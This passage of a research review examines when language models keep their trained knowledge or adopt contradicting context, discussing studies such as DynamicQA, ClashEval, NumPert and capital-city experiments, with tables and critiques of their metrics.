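| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 55.8% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 25.3% | 24.7% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 33.0% | 30.8% | 40.2% |

All seven models corrected confident mistakes less often than uncertain ones, although the difference for Mistral-7B was under one percentage point. Five of the seven also kept confident correct verdicts more often than uncertain ones, but the difference for Phi-4 was negligible. The two exceptions, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3, are weak evidence against the hypothesis because Qwen3-32B's rates were very unstable, with standard deviations above 20 points, and Llama 3's two rates differed by only three points.

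Models kept their confident wrong verdicts at least as often as their confident correct ones. GPT-4o mini kept about 75% of its confident wrong verdicts when it read genuine evidence, but only 40% of its confident correct verdicts when it read false evidence. Only DeepSeek-V3 clearly kept more of its correct verdicts. The false evidence may have been more direct, since GPT-4o wrote it to contradict the original. Even so, the figures don't show that these models resist more when they are right.

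Most of the confident correct verdicts were refutations, while GPT-4o mini's uncertain correct verdicts were mostly confirmations (71%). Some of the apparent effect of confidence may therefore come from models being less likely to change a "refute" verdict than a "confirm" verdict.

A smaller test on public-health claims, with more than two possible verdicts, reversed the pattern. Phi-4 kept 29.5% of its confident correct verdicts and 54.6% of its uncertain ones, while Llama 3 kept 30.7% and 39.6%. Both models also corrected confident mistakes more often than uncertain ones. The test therefore failed to replicate the effect of confidence in either model. Sun and colleagues present it as confirming their main results, based on each model's overall balance between correction and persistence.

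The definition of confidence may contribute to these differences. A claim counts as uncertain if even one run gives a different verdict, so the groups depend on the number of runs. In a check with Llama 3, the share of uncertain claims leveled off only after about 20 runs.

### DynamicQA and facts that change

Some facts change over time, so training text may contain several answers to the same question. We might expect the competing answers to leave a model uncertain and more willing to accept a document. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found the opposite with three kinds of facts:

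- *Static* facts have a single answer. The 2,500 questions concern facts with no recorded edits in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia.
- *Temporal* facts change over time. The 2,495 questions concern facts with more than one Wikidata edit, and the most edited has 23.
- *Disputable* facts depend on the viewpoint. The 694 questions come from controversial Wikipedia articles in which one editor changed a word and another changed it back.

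The researchers paired each question with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. For static and temporal facts, they made a second version by substituting a similar entity. For disputable facts, the two answers came from the two sides of the editing dispute. They gave the 11,378 question-passage pairs to three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.

A model counted as *persuaded* if it switched to the document's answer and *stubborn* if it repeated a prior answer that differed from the document's.

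| Facts | Persuaded: Llama 2 | Persuaded: Mistral | Persuaded: Qwen2 | Stubborn: Llama 2 | Stubborn: Mistral | Stubborn: Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Temporal | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| Disputable | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 7.4% |

Documents persuaded the models 17 to 19 percentage points less often on temporal facts than on static ones, but the stubborn share rose by only 0.6 to 3.2 points. Most of the difference comes from cases that were neither persuaded nor stubborn. The model can have already agreed with the document in only a few of these, because without a document the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly. In most of them, the model probably gave an answer that matched neither its original one nor the document's.

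Among persuaded and stubborn cases, Llama 2 adopted the document's answer 93% of the time for static facts and 87% for temporal ones. The figures were 93% and 88% for Mistral, and 90% and 86% for Qwen2. All three models kept their old answers more often for temporal facts, but still rarely.

### Edit counts predicted persuasion better than semantic entropy

Marjanović and colleagues then used a regression to test what distinguished persuaded from stubborn cases among the temporal facts. They scaled each of the five predictors to have a standard deviation of one, so a coefficient of −0.08 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in that predictor goes with an 8-percentage-point drop in the probability that the model adopts the document's answer.

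| Predictor | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Wikidata edits | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Popularity of the answer | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Popularity of the subject | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Semantic entropy without the document | 0.002 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Semantic entropy with the document | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The coefficient for semantic entropy without the document was indistinguishable from zero in Llama 2, and small in the other two models, positive in one and negative in the other. It would be clearly positive if models gave up uncertain knowledge more easily. More edits went with less adoption in all three models. Augenstein, a co-author, calls the number of edits the strongest and most consistent negative indicator, though the answer's popularity had a slightly larger coefficient in Mistral. No regression explained more than 20% of the variation.

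These results count against the idea that models accept contradicting context more readily when they are uncertain, but they do not refute it, partly because of how the experiment computed semantic entropy. The average values range from about 10 to 19, yet the entropy of ten answers cannot exceed 2.30. The formula averages the negative log probabilities of the groups of answers without first scaling those probabilities to add up to one, so long or unusually worded answers can raise the result even when they agree.

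Suppose all ten replies mean the same thing, but each has a probability of one in a million. The group's probability is then 0.00001, and the formula gives −ln(0.00001) ≈ 11.5, although all ten agree on the answer. The results may therefore be weak because the measure is noisy, rather than because uncertainty is irrelevant.

The number of edits is a proxy for how often a fact has changed, not a measure of a model's uncertainty, and editors may also revise an entry to correct a mistake. Llama 2's average semantic entropy without documents was slightly lower for temporal facts (17.4) than for static ones (17.7). The finding that often-edited facts resist updating is therefore not evidence that facts the model is uncertain about also resist it.

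The models also had low accuracy without documents, so DynamicQA mostly shows how models replace wrong answers and provides little evidence about whether they keep correct answers they are sure of. Marjanović and colleagues expected the effects to be weaker in models larger than the three they tested.

### Persuasion scores measure movement, not adoption

DynamicQA also reports a score for how far a document shifts the model's answers. It adapts a measure from Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. Their *persuasion score* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's answers with and without the context. For a question q, a context c and possible answers a,

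persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × ln[ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The result is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A score of 0 means that the context left the probabilities unchanged. The *susceptibility score* of a question is the average persuasion score over contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

susceptibility(q) = Σ꜀ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

A large score does not necessarily mean that the model adopted the document's answer. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that the model gives the more probable one:

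| Probability of the document's answer without the document | With the document | Persuasion score | Model's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 3.8 nats | the document's |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.37 nats | the document's |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 2.1 nats | its own |

The calculation for the first row is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 4.05 − 0.23 ≈ 3.8

The first two documents are equally successful, but one score is ten times the other because the model started further away. The third document does not change the answer but scores higher than the second.

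Du and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested a Pythia model on questions about 122 topics. They compared contexts that made the model switch to the answer given in the context with contexts that left its answer unchanged. The contexts that made it switch had significantly higher scores in only 59% of topics for open questions and 34% for yes-or-no questions.

In DynamicQA, the average score was lower for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones in all three models. The starting probability of the document's answers doesn't explain this gap. A higher starting probability would lower the score even with equal adoption, but Marjanović and colleagues found that the answers started out less probable for temporal and disputable facts, which should have raised the scores.

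The regression on edit counts does not depend on the persuasion score either. It must be predicting adoption, although the paper's table describes the predicted quantity as the persuasion score. When all predictors are standardized, the intercept of a linear regression equals the average outcome. The intercepts here are 0.87, 0.88 and 0.86, which match persuaded cases as a share of persuaded and stubborn cases combined.

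The persuasion score could, however, help explain why semantic entropy had almost no correlation with it in Llama 2 (0.003). An uncertain model may already give the document's answer a fair probability, so it can adopt that answer with a low score. If uncertain models adopt the answer more often but their probabilities shift less, the two effects could cancel out. This cannot be the whole explanation, because entropy did not predict adoption in Llama 2 either.

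The starting probabilities suggest a better explanation of why models resisted contradictions of facts that change over time. A model can be unsure of its own answer and still assign the document's answer a low probability. Similarly, someone who cannot remember which of three people runs a company may still reject a fourth name. Confidence in the prior answer does not capture this because it does not show how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives.

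### Health claims that models moved on despite low uncertainty

Confidence also predicted little in *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026). The study asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Four claims were clearly false (for example, that 5G networks sever bonds in human DNA), four exaggerated a real effect, and four were broadly reasonable but stated in absolute terms. The models then read a counter-claim. Its attributed source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial.

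Qi and Lerman measured how far the rating moved toward the counter-claim and divided this by the strength of the challenge:

trust elasticity = movement toward the counter-claim / (source level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4, so a two-point change counts as 2 after the weakest challenge and 0.125 after the strongest. For the two models whose token probabilities were available, the researchers also computed the entropy over the seven ratings.

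The size of the elasticity correlated only weakly with the two indicators of uncertainty, and with a different indicator in each model. In Qwen3.5-9B, it correlated with overconfidence, which is stated confidence minus the certainty implied by the entropy (r = 0.18). In Llama-3.3-70B, it correlated with how much the entropy changed after the counter-claim (r = 0.19). Each correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The p-values were also calculated as if the 192 data points per model were independent, although they come from 12 claims with 16 variations each.

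Neither indicator is a clean test of prior confidence, since the change in entropy is known only after the model has read the challenge. The results for individual claims are more informative. Llama started with almost no entropy on claims about the ketogenic diet and ice baths, yet its average elasticity was 0.88 on both, among its highest values. Its highest elasticity, 1.49, was on a claim about stretching, where its entropy started at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. So some ratings moved considerably even when the model started out certain, though it was uncertain about the one that moved most. The near-zero entropies need caution, because they conflict with the paper's report elsewhere that entropy never fell much below 0.35 in either model.

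### Stated confidence follows the willingness to commit

Stated confidence may reflect how likely a model is to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and reported their confidence. In a separate step, each model was shown its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

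In four models that did not write out their reasoning, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher token-probability score than a randomly chosen wrong one 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. It had higher stated confidence, on a labeled scale, 53% to 65% of the time. But stated confidence was 5 to 26 percentage points better at predicting whether the model would commit to its answer than whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities mostly predicted commitment and correctness about equally well.

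Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment (median 64%) but not correctness (49%, no better than chance). Models that reason before answering showed the same gap between commitment and correctness in 15 of 16 comparisons. On one set of questions, however, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so stated confidence could not be used to rank them.

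Kumaran's models decided whether to show an answer, not whether to keep it after reading a contradicting document. If the readiness to commit carries over to such conflicts, stated confidence could predict which answers a model will keep but provide little evidence about whether it should keep them.

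## What counts as a large deviation, and do models reject it?

Models tend to reject very large errors more often than small ones, but it is unclear why. A false value can be far from the truth, far from the model's own answer, implausible in itself, or out of place in the surrounding text. ClashEval controlled only the distance from the truth, and the other properties often changed with it. When researchers wrote a new passage around a false answer instead of swapping a word in an existing one, models accepted far more of the contradictions. In earlier experiments, models may therefore have rejected some false values because the text had visibly been altered.

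### Four meanings of deviation

- *Distance from the truth* compares the document's value with the correct answer.
- *Distance from the prior answer* compares it with what the model answered without the document.
- *Implausibility* is how unlikely a claim is given general knowledge. A reader can often judge it without knowing the correct answer.
- *Incoherence* is a clash between the claim and the rest of the document.

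Two of ClashEval's questions show that these properties need not occur together. One asks for the Olympic record in the men's 100 meters, which is 9.63 seconds. Multiplying it by 0.8, one of the mildest changes in the experiment, gives about 7.7 seconds, which no human could run. Another question mentions an Iranian village with a population of 35 in 8 families. If a document gave the population as 350, the error would be tenfold, but the number alone would not look suspicious because 350 is an ordinary size for a village. The full sentence would still look suspicious, because it would imply almost 44 people per family.

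A model has no direct access to the truth, so a claim's distance from the truth can affect the model's reply only through what it learned in training or the text in its prompt. Plotting acceptance against this distance describes the model's behavior without explaining it. Some later work, including *Task Matters* (2025), treats plausibility as a separate variable.

### GPT-4o's replies under each definition

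The olanzapine question shows that the choice of reference point can reverse the order of two errors. The correct maximum dose was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's prior answer was 20 mg. ClashEval's logarithmic scale uses this formula:

distance = |ln(value in the document / reference value)|

For a document that gives 12 mg, the distance is |ln(12/30)| ≈ 0.92 from the truth and |ln(12/20)| ≈ 0.51 from the prior answer. The five documents compare as follows:

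| Dose in the document | Distance from the truth | Distance from the prior answer | GPT-4o's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 0 | 0.41 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 0.41 | 0.81 | 45 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.92 | 0.51 | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 2.30 | 1.90 | 20 mg |
| 300 mg | 2.30 | 2.71 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted doses up to 0.41 away from the truth and rejected those at 0.92 or more, so a single cutoff on distance from the truth fits all five replies. No cutoff on distance from its prior answer of 20 mg fits them, because it rejected 12 mg but accepted 45 mg, which is further away.

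The replies fit the correct dose better than the dose GPT-4o gave when asked alone, possibly because the prior answer shows only the model's first choice. GPT-4o may have assigned 30 mg almost as much probability as 20 mg, which would make 45 mg less surprising. Another possible reason is that the question asks for a *maximum*. If a model has learned that some patients take 20 mg a day, that knowledge contradicts a maximum of 12 mg but not one of 45 mg. The direction of the error would then matter as well as its size, but the formula uses the absolute value, which discards the direction.

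Neither distance explains GPT-4o's replies about when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of the US House Administration Committee. The reference answer was 1976, and GPT-4o's prior answer was 1975.

| Year in the document | Years from the truth | Years from the prior answer | GPT-4o's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 0 | 1 | 1976 |
| 1965 | 11 | 10 | 1965 |
| 1987 | 11 | 12 | 1977 |
| 1899 | 77 | 76 | 1975 |
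| 2053 | 77 | 78 | 1975 |

The years 1965 and 1987 are equally far from the correct year and almost equally far from GPT-4o's prior answer, yet GPT-4o accepted only 1965. When the document said 1987, the model answered 1977, which matched neither the document nor its prior answer. Plausibility could explain the difference, because Thompson served in the House from 1955 to 1980 and so could have become chairman in 1965 but not in 1987. GPT-4o may have learned his years of service in training, or other dates in the passage may have ruled out 1987.

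In two other cases, GPT-4o gave the right answer after reading a document with an absurd one. Without the document, it wrongly named Tatiana Poutchek as Whitney Jones's partner at a 2007 tennis tournament. It correctly answered Sandy Gumulya after reading a document that comically changed the name to "Sandy Bubbleyumya". It also changed its answer about a man's birthplace from Kharkiv to the correct Simferopol after reading "Simpsonsopolis". The correct name may have remained elsewhere in each document, or GPT-4o may have reconstructed it from the distorted version.

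Both replies count as rejections of the document's answer, but GPT-4o did not return to its prior answer in either. Some of the fall in the context preference rate at extreme alterations may therefore come from models correcting the text rather than relying on their own knowledge. Wu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we cannot tell how often models did this.

### A tenfold error can be more plausible than the original

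A large multiplier does not always make a claim less believable. In the same set of examples, Wu and colleagues list the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 meters in speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of 728 km/h. *Italy's Ghiotto crushes 10,000m world record while USA's Stolz triumphs yet again* (ISU, 2025) reports that Davide Ghiotto's world record of 12:25.69, set in January 2025, was 5.05 seconds faster than Nils van der Poel's time at the 2022 Olympics, so the Olympic record when Wu and colleagues built the dataset was 12:30.74.

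GPT-4o gave 49.45 seconds when asked alone, and then replied to the altered documents as follows:

| Multiplier | Time in the document | GPT-4o's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.904 seconds | 49.45 seconds |
| 0.4 | 19.618 seconds | 19.618 seconds |
| 1.5 | 1:13.567 | 1:13.567 |
| 10 | 8:10.450 | 8:10.450 |

The tenfold time is still more than four minutes too fast for a 10,000-meter race, but it is the most realistic of the five times, including the reference. On the logarithmic scale, it is 0.43 from the real record, while the reference time is 2.72 away. If GPT-4o had judged the documents by how plausible the skating times were, it should have found the tenfold time, the largest upward alteration, easiest to accept.

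The example probably pairs the time with the wrong event. Caeleb Dressel won the 100-meter butterfly at the Tokyo Olympics in 49.45 seconds, and ClashEval also includes swimming records. GPT-4o's prior answer would make sense if it had received the swimming question. The altered times also have a small error. They are multiples of 49.045 instead of 49.45, which would happen if a program read ".45" as 45 thousandths of a second. Wu and colleagues released the dataset, so other researchers can check which question belongs to this time.

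GPT-4o accepted absurd times under either reading. If the question was about the butterfly, it accepted a time that implied swimming at two and a half times the record speed, and a record time of more than eight minutes for two lengths of an Olympic pool. It rejected the time that was ten times too short but accepted the one that was ten times too long, although ClashEval's scale treats the two errors as equal.

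### Early evidence from swapped names and numbers

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues tested whether models were more likely to reject obviously wrong answers. They trained T5, a text-generating model from Google, on a standard set of search questions with retrieved passages. They then tested it on passages in which they had replaced the answer with something of the same type or of a different type.

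With same-type substitutes, T5's resistance depended on whether it had seen the answer in training. Its memorization ratio, the share of prior answers among all prior and context answers, was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not.

Substitutes of the wrong type raised the memorization ratio on the first two groups of questions, most of all when a name replaced a number or date. In those cases, T5 gave its original answer at least 83% of the time. The 83% figure may overstate T5's resistance, because it comes from a chart of memorization ratios rather than shares of all replies. T5 was more likely to accept the substitute when the original answer was a person, place or organization. On new questions with unfamiliar answers, resistance remained low even when the substitute was nonsensical.

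When T5 rejected a false answer, it often failed to give the correct one. One altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and T5 answered "the oiled bird" instead of "The Crazy Chicken". Longpre and colleagues examined replies that matched neither the original answer nor the substitute, 40 for each kind of substitute. T5's answer was absent from the passage in 65% of the cases with wrong-type substitutes and 47.5% of those with same-type ones.

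A substitute answer of the right type can still be absurd. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives an example in which same-type substitution supplied "Heartbreak Hotel", an Elvis Presley song, as the team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. The paper tested more sensible substitutes and concluded that models subtly favor the more reasonable candidate, even when they mostly copy from the text. Because same-type errors vary so much in plausibility, an average over them reveals little about how implausibility affects acceptance.

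### Models accept more when the whole passage fits the false answer

Replacing one name in a passage can leave other details that support the original answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." When asked for the capital of the United States with this sentence in the prompt, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. The error is large by any measure, but the mention of the Washington Monument also contradicts it, so the reply does not show whether ChatGPT rejected the claim because of the size of the error or because of the monument.

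To reduce such clashes, Xie and colleagues generated new passages from scratch:

1. They asked a model a question and had it write out its answer with supporting background.
2. They chose a contradicting answer, and ChatGPT wrote a passage in support of it.
3. A separate language model checked that each passage supported its intended answer.
4. They gave the original model its own background passage and discarded questions on which it changed its answer.

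The experimenters kept only the questions that the model answered consistently. For each one, the model then had to choose between its original answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain". The contradicting answer was sometimes correct, because the model had answered some of these questions wrongly.

The same models that mostly resisted word-swapped passages accepted most of the generated ones. For questions about facts from Wikidata, the paper gives these memorization ratios for prompts with different mixes of evidence:

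| Model | Two contradicting passages | One contradicting, one supporting |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.3% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 58.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 58.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.7% | 45.9% |
| Vicuna 33B | 4.6% | 51.7% |

The models almost always abandoned their answers when all the evidence contradicted them. They did so less consistently on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, where the ratio with two contradicting passages ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna 7B.

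Adding one supporting passage made every model much more likely to keep its answer. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, but ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B still chose the contradicting answer more than half the time when given one passage on each side. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

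The effect of supporting evidence suggests that models resist word-swapped passages because these passages still contain evidence for the original answer. For example, a passage that calls London the capital but still mentions the Washington Monument supports both answers, so it resembles the mixed prompts in the second column more than the contradicting prompts in the first.

Larger models were also more resistant to word-swapped passages. Longpre and colleagues had found the same pattern in T5, whose memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent sentences, in part because they memorize more. But better memory alone could explain the pattern.

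The experiment does not isolate coherence either, since the generated passages also include arguments for their answers. One example presents Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites an official government website and mentions a royal palace in the town. This passage is more coherent than one in which Néma merely replaces Paris, but it also provides more evidence and repeats the false answer more often. Any of these differences could make a model more likely to accept it.

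Implausibility may still affect whether models accept a fluent passage. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which models kept their original answers after reading generated passages. In most of them, the passage either contradicted common sense that was hard to override or did not directly contradict the original answer.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between the two studies to coherence. He reports that models kept their original answer 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' experiment and followed the context 96% of the time in Xie and colleagues'. The 47% does not match the ratios of 1.5% to 29.5% that Longpre and colleagues list for their main model. The two studies also used very different models, which could also explain the gap. The comparison within Xie and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because the same models received both kinds of passage. Jeripity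 Venkata acknowledges that his own experiment did not vary coherence.

### Which ClashEval results the objection affects

This objection applies most strongly to four of ClashEval's six domains: years, Olympic records, names and places. For these, Wu and colleagues appear to have replaced the answer directly in the original text. They account for 5,110 of the 9,980 altered documents, or about 51%. For the other two domains, drug doses and news, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o generate the altered excerpts.

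The clashes would differ by domain. In a biography, a false year can conflict with the dates of other events. A false name can conflict with another mention of the same person, which might explain how GPT-4o recovered "Sandy Gumulya". The Olympic records come from tables of many events, so if an excerpt included neighboring rows, a false time for 100 meters could appear next to a shorter, genuine time for 200 meters.

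A rewritten excerpt can still contradict itself. If a passage gives a starting dose of 10 mg and a maximum of 30 mg, changing the maximum to 24 mg leaves the passage consistent, but changing it to 3 mg puts the maximum below the starting dose. Larger errors are more likely to create such contradictions, so the acceptance rate would fall as errors grew even if the model only checked the passage for internal consistency.

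This behavior would still be useful in a RAG system, since careless errors often leave contradictions in a document. But it would offer little protection against a forger who changed every related number. It also would not show that the model compared the document with its own knowledge.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same false value in the original passage with one word changed, in a passage written to fit the false value, and in a sentence on its own. If models resisted large errors equally in all three, incoherence could not be the main reason. It probably would be the main reason if they resisted them only in the passage with the changed word. ClashEval used only one version of each alteration.

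Jeripity Venkata's experiment used single sentences, so the false claims had no surrounding text to contradict. The false answers were drawn at random from the same category as the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.1% of them, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick rejected them more often. Some of the 60 claims it rejected were historically impossible, such as one that an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE was the father of US senator Rand Paul. Conflict with a longer passage can't explain these rejections. Implausibility could, but so could prior knowledge, because Llama already had the correct answer in most of the 60 cases.

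The other models' acceptance rates suggest that implausibility alone is often not enough to make a model reject context. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) similarly found that two small models tended to accept implausible medical evidence even when the prompt flagged it.

### Smaller numerical errors are harder to catch in fact-checking

More recently, in *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested whether models notice a wrong number when the prompt also contains the correct one. They took real claims from fact-checking sites, altered the number in each claim, and asked models whether the claim was true or false given the unaltered evidence.

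A model can do this task, known as fact verification, by comparing two texts without knowing anything about the subject, whereas the question answering in ClashEval requires it to compare the document with what it learned in training. A rejection also means something different, because a model that rejects an altered claim in NumPert is agreeing with the document. NumPert can therefore show how large a discrepancy has to be before models act on it, but not whether they prefer their own knowledge.

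The table gives the share of altered claims that models correctly labeled false when the prompt contained no worked examples. All the claims were originally true.

| Model | Raised by 10% and written in words | Changed by 40% or 50% and rounded | Replaced with random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.4% | 93.5% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 88.8% | 90.6% |
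| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.5% | 87.6% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.8% | 78.2% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.8% | 68.2% | 78.9% |

Every model in the paper's main comparison caught the 10% changes less often than the 40% or 50% changes. The gap ranged from about 4 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 to 33 for a DeepSeek model. This fits the pattern in ClashEval, although here the models could see the correct number.

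The comparison is rough because the format of the numbers changed along with their size. The smaller errors are written in words, while the larger ones are round figures preceded by "about". Writing numbers in words does not seem to reduce accuracy by itself. When Aarnes and Setty spelled out the *correct* number, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points for ten of the eleven model configurations.

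The sizes of the changes are also uncertain. The appendix describes the changes in the first column as 10% increases, but one of the paper's examples changes 12 to "fifteen", and another changes $5,000,000 to "fifty million dollars". A model accepted the fifty million claim even though the evidence gave the original figure. The random replacements had the same number of digits as the originals, so they could be nearly correct or several times too large.

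The models also labeled many unaltered true claims as false. GPT-5 accepted only 76.2% of the true claims, so its high detection rates partly reflect a general tendency to reject claims. GPT-4o mini accepted 85.4% but missed many more errors.

Aarnes and Setty created large errors by putting a minus sign in front of percentages, changing "4%" to "-4%", for example. GPT-4o rejected 47.1% of these claims and GPT-5 only 33.3%, though there were only 51 of them. In the reasoning that the researchers examined, models often treated the minus sign as a typo and judged the claim without it. GPT-4o may have made a similar correction when it turned "Sandy Bubbleyumya" into the correct name. In fact verification, correcting the error leads to the wrong verdict, because the task is to judge the claim as written.

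The prompt also affected how large an error models tolerated. When Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered claims with the correct verdicts, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode caught 90.1% of the nominal 10% changes, up from 78.2%. One claim gave $330,000 where the evidence had $300,000. In the model's written reasoning, this difference counted as minor without the examples and as a significant mismatch with them. The stricter standard also lowered Qwen's acceptance of unaltered true claims from 86.0% to 71.2%.

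## Do models hold on more firmly to facts about well-known entities?

When a prompt contradicts what they learned, models usually keep facts about famous countries, people and films more often than facts about obscure ones. But the difference can disappear in prompts where a model accepts nearly every false claim. Fame is only an indirect measure of how firmly a model has stored a particular fact. In an experiment that varied how often facts appeared in training, frequent repetition made a model resist contradictions only if the training text also contained some errors.

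### Fame, repetition and memorization

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The answer might depend on the popularity of the subject, Poland, and of the false substitute, London. The number of times Poland and Warsaw appear together in training text, their co-occurrence count, is a closer measure of how often the model encountered the fact itself. Memorization strength is a property of the trained model, and researchers have to infer it from the model's behavior, for example from whether it still answers Warsaw when they reword the question.

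These quantities often rise together, but not always. A model may firmly store which country an obscure Polish village is in, because most texts that mention the village probably also mention Poland.

How often a subject and an answer appear together in training text seems to affect how models store the fact that links them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted these co-occurrences in the training text of OLMo, an open research model. The more frequent they were for a type of fact, the more likely the model was to represent the link between subject and answer in a simple linear form. The paper analyzes how facts are stored, so it leaves open whether models also keep such facts when a document contradicts them.

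### Page views as a measure of popularity

Several experiments on popularity use PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions from *When Not to Trust Language Models*. The paper uses templates to turn Wikidata facts into questions, covering 16 types of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. It measures a subject's popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

Counting an entity's mentions in the training text would be more direct than using page views, but linking names to entities across billions of tokens takes a great deal of computation, and developers often keep the text secret. Page views are easy to collect, and a system can look them up without knowing the answer because they depend only on the subject of the question.

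Page views are only a moderate guide to what a model knows. When models had no documents, the correlation between page views and correct answers ranged from about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters to about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 tested. Accuracy showed no trend with page views on questions about which country something is in, probably because models can often guess the country from a name. Models also guess common answers, such as "red" for a color. They can therefore be right about an obscure subject without having stored the fact.

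Larger models mainly gained knowledge about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time, compared with about 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters. If models resist contradictions because they have stored a fact, we would expect the gap in resistance between famous and obscure subjects to widen as models grow.

### False capitals for 248 countries

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, extended the Poland example to 248 countries, which they combined with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They recorded whether GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters gave the real capital or the one in the prompt. Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each name appeared in its 210 million documents.

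The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often models kept its real capital when the context gave a false one. Models also adopted frequently mentioned false capitals, such as Beijing, less often than rarely mentioned ones, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. One possible reason is that a false sentence about Beijing contradicts two facts the model has learned, the country's real capital and that Beijing is the capital of China, while one about Palikir may contradict only the first.

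Larger models kept the real capital more often. The increase appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries, then for rarer ones as the models grew, much as we would expect from the PopQA results.

The 62,992 prompts reuse the same countries, so they provide less evidence than that many independent prompts would. Yu and colleagues divided the frequency scale into ten groups of only about 25 countries each, so a few unusual countries could affect a group's result. Some of the apparent resistance for frequently mentioned countries may also arise because models know more of their capitals, since a model cannot hold on to a capital it never learned.

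Yu and colleagues also found a single attention head in Pythia-1.4B that promotes the memorized answer. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. When they reversed and scaled down this head's contribution, the model gave the false capital 88% of the time and the real one 4%. The false capital was therefore still available to the model when it would normally have given the real one.

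### Why the effect vanished in some newer models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31 models and 218 countries. They counted a model as showing the frequency effect if it met two conditions. The rank correlation between a country's frequency and how often the model kept the country's real capital had to be at least 0.3, and the model had to keep the real capital at least 5 percentage points more often for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the least frequent tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions, including most of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Ministral models. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two of the largest models tested, showed no correlation.

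Fouilhé and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Qwen3 models reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have learned even rarely mentioned capitals well. The frequency scores may also be misleading, because they come from a general list of word frequencies rather than from Qwen3's training text.

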